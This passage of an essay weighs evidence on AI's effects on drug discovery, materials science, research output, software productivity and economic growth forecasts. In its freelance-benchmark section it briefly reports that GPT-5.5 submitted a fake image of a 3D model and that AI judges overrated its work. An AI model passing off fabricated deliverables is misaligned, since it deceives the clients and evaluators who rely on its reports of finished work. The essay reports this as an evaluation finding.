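Scannell and colleagues suggested reasons why this had not helped more. A new drug has to be better than a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies had also come to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against isolated proteins, which may predict effects in patients less well than older methods did.

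In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated how much that last problem could matter. They found that a modest improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than making the test ten or even a hundred times as efficient. On this view, AI could contribute most by identifying which molecules will work in people, and that improvement should show up in phase 2 success rates.

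The decline in new drugs per dollar, known as Eroom's law, stopped around 2010, too early for AI-designed drugs to be the reason. Eroom's law is therefore a poor basis for predicting further decline, but it is still a good example of better tools failing to produce more medicines.

### Better candidates, shorter trials and automated laboratories

One of three replies from people who expect AI to speed up medicine is that better candidates will fail less often. About 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If phase 1 success rose from 50 to 85 per cent and nothing else changed, the approval rate would rise to about 13 per cent. If phase 2 success also rose from 29 to 40 per cent, the rate would exceed 18 per cent, and companies would get more than twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates.

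This would be a large gain, but the strongest evidence so far covers only phase 1, where failures cost least. A molecule that passes phase 1 but fails in phase 2 costs more than one that fails in phase 1. Boston Consulting Group, which first counted the success rates, judged the overall effect to be positive but modest, according to ProMarket. It had to assume that phase 3 success would stay at its historical rate, because AI-designed drugs were only just reaching that phase.

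Trials can also be shorter. In May 2025, Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. A rare mutation left him unable to clear ammonia from his blood. The team designed, tested and manufactured the treatment in about six months. Later that year, FDA leaders proposed a route for approving such therapies on evidence from a few patients.

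Doctors knew which mutation caused the baby's disease and what would probably happen if they did nothing. It is harder to tell whether a drug for pulmonary fibrosis is working, because the disease worsens slowly and at different rates in different people, so researchers need a comparison group. A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many.

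But a trial with fewer patients still has to wait for the disease to progress. The Swedish researchers enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 20 months. Their results on interval cancers appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, partly because it takes two years to see which cancers develop between screenings. Trials could finish sooner if researchers found an early sign, such as a chemical in the blood, that reliably predicted the later outcome. AI might help find such signs, but researchers would have to check them against actual outcomes before relying on them.

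The other reply is that robots can do the laboratory work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. After about 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 per cent. This task suits automation very well, since each reaction is small, fast and easy to measure.

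Insilico also uses an automated laboratory, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each drug programme. This kind of automation mostly shortens discovery, and Amdahl's law suggests that speeding up discovery matters less than speeding up the rest of drug development. Automation could do more for materials and chemistry, where researchers don't have to wait for results from patients.

### Disputed discoveries of new materials

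Materials science has produced some of the largest claims about AI and discovery. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that their AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable enough to make. In a companion article, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets X-ray measurements of the products. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days.

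The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of structures predicted to be stable in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The predictions could still give other researchers a starting point, but they would have to make the materials and find uses for them.

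The criticism of the A-Lab was more serious. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined its products one by one in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Many of the errors involved disorder in crystals. The software predicted compounds in which two metals would occupy separate, regular positions, but in the real samples the metals had probably mixed at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that were already known. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

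The robots made many compounds without human help, which is useful in itself, but the automated check of what they had made was weak. A laboratory that misidentifies its products will make mistakes faster as it becomes more productive.

The other case is a study of scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers released in 2024 while he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the paper, a large company had introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 scientists. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Good experiments on AI and research are rare, so economists wanted figures like these, and Daron Acemoglu was among those who praised the work.

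In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and the paper was withdrawn from the site that hosted it. MIT cited privacy law and did not explain what had gone wrong. The size of the effect is therefore unknown and the 44 per cent figure is unreliable, but the withdrawal is not evidence that AI tools fail to help materials scientists.

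### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Even when AI makes individual scientists more productive, science as a whole may gain less. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000.

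Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led projects 1.37 years sooner. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage in papers and citations when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to try new tools.

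Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that maps papers as points in an abstract space, placing those on similar subjects close together. They then measured how far samples of papers spread from their centre. Samples of papers that used AI spread 4.63 per cent less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results.

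Papers that used AI made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the 4.63 per cent figure does not mean that science as a whole has lost nearly 5 per cent of its topics. The difference is also small compared with the threefold difference in output. It would matter more if AI came to do most research and the pattern continued.

The likely cause is the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI was most common in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funders' priorities explained almost none of the difference. Few questions in biology have a dataset like the one AlphaFold learned from. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for example, often have little data and may be left behind.

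Most of these papers used older forms of machine learning, which need large data sets to find patterns. A model such as GPT-6 can reason about a problem and suggest an experiment even when data are scarce, so it may not narrow science in the same way. Hao and colleagues want developers to build AI that can gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data, because major discoveries have most consistently followed new ways of observing nature.

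## What AI has done to measured output so far

AI can also raise output outside laboratories and hospitals by doing ordinary work such as programming and design. These effects look large when researchers test single tasks and smaller when they count finished products, and they are hard to find in national statistics.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete paid projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects came mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects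 that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The record rose to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for the company's new model, and about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41 per cent by six points in either direction, but it can't explain a rise this large.

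Some of the improvement came from better software around the models and from bigger budgets. In the July tests, a second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models $50. When the testers tried using AI in place of the human judges, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

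The index gives a $200 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. It also leaves out work that involves dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear. A score of 41 per cent therefore does not mean that AI can do 41 per cent of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

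Their employer, Epoch AI, has also tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that meets only two-thirds of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the parts that fall short.

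### A company that doubled its programmers' output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

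Developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used AI more. The rest of the doubling happened across all the developers at once in early 2026. Better AI models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

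Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But most companies would probably gain less than this one, which placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In older parts of its code, the estimated gain was 12 per cent, and the true gain might have been zero.

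The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but people were checking less of the code. The company had three times as many pull requests to review and only one and a half times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and the study has no data on outages, long-term maintenance or sales.

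### From writing code to releasing software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The table shows output after developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

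| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Pull requests doubled at the software company, but its output of finished products may likewise have grown much less.

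Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, since people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human work at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the economy. This is unusually direct evidence for a low value, but it comes from one industry and depends on their model of software production.

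Autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40 per cent but releases by only about 10 per cent. All three tools together increased releases by 30 per cent. The human stages have therefore reduced the gains, but the gains have still grown with better tools.

The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. This reduces the chance that the comparison group included AI users the researchers didn't know about, but other changes between the two years could affect the result. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would raise their activity anyway. The researchers found no similar jump in activity among developers who adopted tools that don't use AI, which makes this explanation less likely. Most of the data come from public projects, so the study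 provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. Many may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Downloads and ratings are also imperfect measures of value, since an app that helps a hundred people with a rare disease could be worth more to them than a popular game is to its players.

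### Productivity, adoption and profits

US labour productivity outside farming grew by about 1.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest quarterly growth since 2020, but growth over longer periods looks ordinary.

| Period | US labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
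| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but no faster than it often did before modern AI. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the latest year.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The surveys cover different companies, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. McKinsey's figure also does not distinguish small effects from large ones, and managers may struggle to tell how much of a change in profit came from AI.

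A rough calculation shows why national productivity figures reveal so little. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 per cent of all work by mid-2026. If AI saved 30 per cent of the labour cost of that work, and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the total gain would be

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025

or a quarter of 1 per cent, spread over several years. The Bureau's preliminary estimate of productivity growth over the latest year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the revised one. A routine revision was therefore larger than the entire gain we would expect from AI so far.

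### A study that finds software in the figures

Some economists think AI's contribution is already visible. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software accounted for half of US productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. Growth rose from 0.8 per cent a year between 2012 and 2017 to 2 per cent a year afterwards, and the paper also attributes half of that increase to software.

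Their method, called growth accounting, adds two effects:

contribution = share of output × TFP growth in making the technology + share of income × growth in the technology per hour worked

The first part is the gain from making the technology more efficiently, and the second is the gain from giving workers more of it. Steam power shows why a new technology can improve quickly and still have little effect. Between 1760 and 1800, steam engines accounted for about 0.2 per cent of British output and 0.1 per cent of income. TFP in making them grew by about 3 per cent a year, and the amount of steam equipment per worker by about 4 per cent. The contribution was

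0.002 × 3 + 0.001 × 4 = 0.01 percentage points a year

Making and delivering software already accounts for about 4 per cent of output in some countries, a share that steam engines did not reach until the 1860s. An improvement in software can therefore affect the whole economy sooner than a similar improvement in steam engines could.

But the study counts all software, including research to develop it, because official statistics don't separate AI from the rest. Bontadini and colleagues argue that companies use AI through new software, and that language models advanced quickly after a breakthrough in 2017. Yet ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the growth they explain came before generative AI was widely used.

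By the study's estimates, software contributed 1 percentage point of the later 2 per cent productivity growth and 0.6 points of the 1.2-point increase. It must therefore have contributed 0.4 points of the earlier 0.8 per cent. Software's contribution grew, but its share of productivity growth was half in both periods. The study is good evidence that software matters to productivity, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement.

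The researchers also estimate that AI could eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. These estimates depend on how much faster the researchers assume AI will improve than other technologies, and don't include any revolution in science.

### What GDP misses

AI might be doing more good than the output figures suggest. GDP leaves out most of the value of free chatbots, and it can miss improvements in quality. If a subscription costs the same as last year but the AI is twice as useful, statisticians have to decide how much of that improvement to count as a fall in price. If they count none of it, measured output stays the same.

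Some AI spending also doesn't show up in GDP because companies record it as a running cost. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) gives the examples of training large models, refining data and creating new applications. Suppose a company spends $1 billion renting computers to train a model. If statisticians treat the model as an investment, like a new factory, GDP rises by $1 billion. If they treat the rent as an ordinary business cost, they subtract it from the company's output, which cancels out the computer owner's sale. GDP then doesn't rise until the model starts to earn money.

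However, these omissions can hide an acceleration only if they keep growing. To hide an extra percentage point of US growth, the missing value would have to rise by roughly $300 billion every year. That much could go unmeasured in GDP for a while, but growth of 30 per cent a year would be very hard to miss.

### How data centres can flatter GDP

Spending on AI can also make its benefits look larger than they are. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it. US investment in computing equipment and software grew by 16.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion by 2030, according to Estevao.

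Suppose a country with an output of $1,000 billion spends $20 billion on data centres in one year and $30 billion in the next. If domestic firms supply everything, the extra $10 billion adds 1 percentage point to growth. If half of it goes on imported equipment, it adds only half a point, because GDP leaves out imports. If the country spends $30 billion again in the third year, data centres add nothing to growth that year. If spending instead falls back to $20 billion, they subtract about a point.

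GDP also doesn't subtract the value equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. A company that replaces its AI chips every five years has to spend a fifth of their cost each year just to keep the same number. GDP counts these replacements as output, although they leave the company no better equipped.

Construction and chip-making are real production and provide real incomes. But growth from building data centres shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, and only the output of AI's users can show whether they are right.

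### Small effects or early ones

AI's effects in these figures may be small because it speeds up tasks that were not limiting output. It may also be too early to see larger effects, because people still use AI for very little of their work and organisations need time to adapt, as factories did with electricity.

If the effects are small, AI will keep getting better at individual projects and writing more code, but releases, sales and profits will rise much more slowly. More businesses will use AI, but the share that report an effect on profit won't rise as much. US productivity growth will stay near 2 per cent a year, and GDP growth will weaken when investment in data centres levels off.

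If the effects are early, profits and output per worker should rise as companies use AI for more of their work. The gains should spread from software to industries such as insurance and retail. Productivity growth should also stay high after the construction boom slows, because companies will get more out of the data centres they already have.

The weak national figures do little to settle the question, because AI use is still so low that we would expect weak figures on either reading. They also can't reflect Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after the third quarter ended. The software company's experience supports the early reading, because its developers gained more as they used AI more. The GitHub results support the small reading more, though releases also rose as the tools improved.

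Official productivity figures will probably take years to show whether AI's effect is large or small. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises total factor productivity by about 3 per cent by 2030, or less than 1 percentage point a year. Average US productivity growth changed by almost that much between the last two business cycles, and the pandemic has distorted several years of the data. Three or four years of productivity growth above 3 per cent, continuing after data-centre spending levelled off, would be much better evidence of a large effect than one strong quarter. If people used AI for a tenth of all work and productivity growth stayed near 2 per cent, the argument that the gains were merely late would be much weaker.

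## What forecasters, surveys and markets expect

Productivity statistics will take years to show how large AI's effect is, so governments and investors have to rely on judgement until then. Some people publish forecasts or answer surveys, and others reveal their expectations when they invest, lend or bet.

### Published forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The estimates depend heavily on the forecaster's method.

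| Method | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adding up savings task by task | 0.07 to 1.5 |
| Comparing AI with electricity and computers | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Adding faster innovation to a one-off gain | 2.8 |
| Modelling an economy where machines come to do every task | 18 to 30 |

Forecasters who add up savings start from a list of tasks that AI can do and leave the rest of the economy as it is, so they can't get explosive growth. Those who assume that enough computing will automate everything rule out permanent weak links. Forecasts that start from individual tasks also differ because of their inputs. Daron Acemoglu expected companies to automate 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and got the lowest figure in the table. Goldman Sachs thought AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and got 1.5 percentage points.

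Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 per cent a year, more than 200 times the yearly average of Acemoglu's forecast. AI Frontiers describes the gap as 25-fold because it compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's total for ten years.

The fourteen forecasts are also not fully independent. Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all used the same estimate, from one earlier study of computer vision, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of exposed tasks. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity gain of 1.5 points from earlier forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's. The highest figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

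Nearly all such studies cover what AI could help people produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that few address what the extra productivity will be for. A forecast that leaves this out could be too high if there is little demand for what AI makes cheap, or too low if AI leads to products in great demand.

### Asking people to assume the same AI

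Published forecasts make it hard to tell whether people disagree about AI or about economics, because each forecaster imagines a different AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate the two in a survey published with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions) and 401 members of the public.

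Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average, between October 2025 and February 2026. They first forecast the US economy without any special assumptions. They then gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, and forecast the economy again for each level:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
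- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents were told that regulation and other obstacles might still delay adoption.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly US growth. It combines the AI company staff with the policy researchers, as the institute did.

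| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, which leaves little time for AI to affect growth before then, so the figures for 2045–2049 are more informative. By then, machines that surpass people at most tasks would have existed for at least 15 years, yet the experts still expect growth of only about 4 per cent. But the median economist gives a 10 per cent chance that growth in this scenario will exceed 7 per cent, and the median AI professional gives the same chance that it will exceed 9.3 per cent.

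The economists' main reason is slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect people to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they also cited trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

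In Jones and Tonetti's equations, with σ at 0.3, growth of 3.5 per cent a year requires machines to take over slightly more than 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with a historical rate of about 1.7 per cent. The economists' forecast therefore implies that machines able to do most work would replace people only slightly faster than earlier machines did. That could happen if institutions are very slow to change or people strongly prefer work done by humans. Alternatively, respondents may not have fully accounted for the scenario in their forecasts. The institute suspects that some stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions.

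### Capability or its effects

On average, the economists gave a 39 per cent chance to the slow scenario, 47 per cent to the moderate one and 14 per cent to the rapid one. Their median growth forecasts up to 2030 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 per cent

which matches their overall forecast. Economists who became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their growth forecast by less than a percentage point.

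This is why disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is has so little effect on the survey's growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. That difference changes a growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

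The institute also divided the total variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability accounts for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

Cunningham had concluded the opposite from the published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Both findings can be right, because they concern different people. Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's assume very different AI. The survey found few people who expect growth near 30 per cent, so it can't show why they disagree with everyone else. Two respondents who both assumed the rapid scenario may also have pictured different capabilities, such as better or worse robots, and the method would count that as a disagreement about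 economics. The respondents' written explanations suggest that this was a minor problem.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a second group of experts that answers questions about AI every month, supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### What the public expects

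Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much more productive it would make them, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The researchers did not ask for GDP forecasts. They put the median answers into their economic model.

The result is close to their middle scenario, in which growth passes 5 per cent a year by 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly about GDP growth in its survey, respondents expected an average of 2.4 per cent up to 2030.

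The surveys used different people and questions, and a set of median answers may not describe what any one person believes. Still, the gap suggests that people can expect a lot from AI without working out what it would do to GDP. It doesn't show which answer is better, because the model may leave out obstacles that people sense but can't name, or people may be repeating the growth rate they are used to.

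### Why the arguments change few minds

In *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 conversation with Tamay Besiroglu, asks why neither side has persuaded the other. His evidence includes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 5 per cent and the median AI expert at 25 per cent.

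The participants read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent and the experts' had not changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

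Clancy thinks people rightly stay close to their starting beliefs because the arguments are weak. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. An economic model that predicts explosive growth only under some assumptions gives readers little reason to change their minds.

Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and new evidence multiplies them:

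new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree about whether explosive growth is coming. If the evidence is twice as likely in a world where it is coming as in one where it isn't, someone who believed the chance was 2.5 per cent would move to about 5 per cent, and someone who believed it was 25 per cent would move to 40 per cent. The first person would need evidence 13 times as likely in an explosive world to reach 25 per cent.

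In a Kent Clark Center poll of European economists, the economist Nicholas Bloom gave an example of such a starting belief. He wrote that GDP growth had been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years was "far too fast for any big invention to change GDP". His argument doesn't depend on what AI can do, so news about AI will hardly affect it. It would be much weaker if AI, unlike earlier inventions, could do research and replace workers in general.

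### What interest rates could reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected advanced AI soon would drive up real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether they expected AI to make people much richer or to kill everyone. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save now, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow.

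In the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1 per cent and the other terms at zero, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

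In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument is stronger against a near-certain explosion than against a possible one. Suppose investors see a chance p that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, people will be so rich, or so dead, that the money is worth nothing to them. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, which raises its yearly yield by about

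−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

If investors see a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth, the yield rises by 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. If they see a 10 per cent chance, it rises by only 0.35 points, and changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. So rates could be low even if investors give explosive growth the same chance that many forecasters do.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to rich people, and they would then have less reason to borrow today.

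*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bonds responded to 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

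That is the opposite of what we would expect from good news about AI if Chow and colleagues are right. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Another explanation is that AI may move income towards rich people who save more of it, which pushes yields down. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI may also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer.

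Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. Their results are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. But if nobody knows whether good news should raise or lower yields, the level of yields is a poor guide to how much growth investors expect.

### What companies' spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from technology companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 per cent of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 per cent for telecoms investment in the late 1990s. The companies could go bankrupt if their profits don't grow to match this spending, so investing this much shows that they expect a large return.

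Wachter and Wachter estimate investment for 2027 at $1,090 billion and assume that the last dollar of it only just pays for itself. In their model, a company's best amount of capital is proportional to how productive its technology is, so to justify that much investment, the AI sector must have become about 2.7 times more productive. This alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, many times what Acemoglu's method gives.

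Wachter and Wachter's higher scenarios add further jumps of the same size, each with a 50 per cent chance in each of two years. If both happen, the extra GDP by 2030 is 58 points according to the abstract, but about 40 according to the introduction. They chose the 50 per cent figure to represent maximum uncertainty and to fit the range of industry forecasts, rather than inferring it from the spending. The 5-point estimate is better grounded, but still depends on the companies being right. The companies may be overoptimistic, as telecoms companies were, or may be spending partly because they fear falling behind their rivals.

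The model is also a reply to the argument from low interest rates. In it, expected long-run growth is about 7 per cent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The future is so uncertain that people also want to save in case the boom never comes, which largely cancels the effect of higher expected growth on the rate.

### A bet at four to one

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet by Ben Moll and Andrew Ho against very fast growth. They lose if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Moll has staked $40,000 and Ho $200,000, against a combined $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

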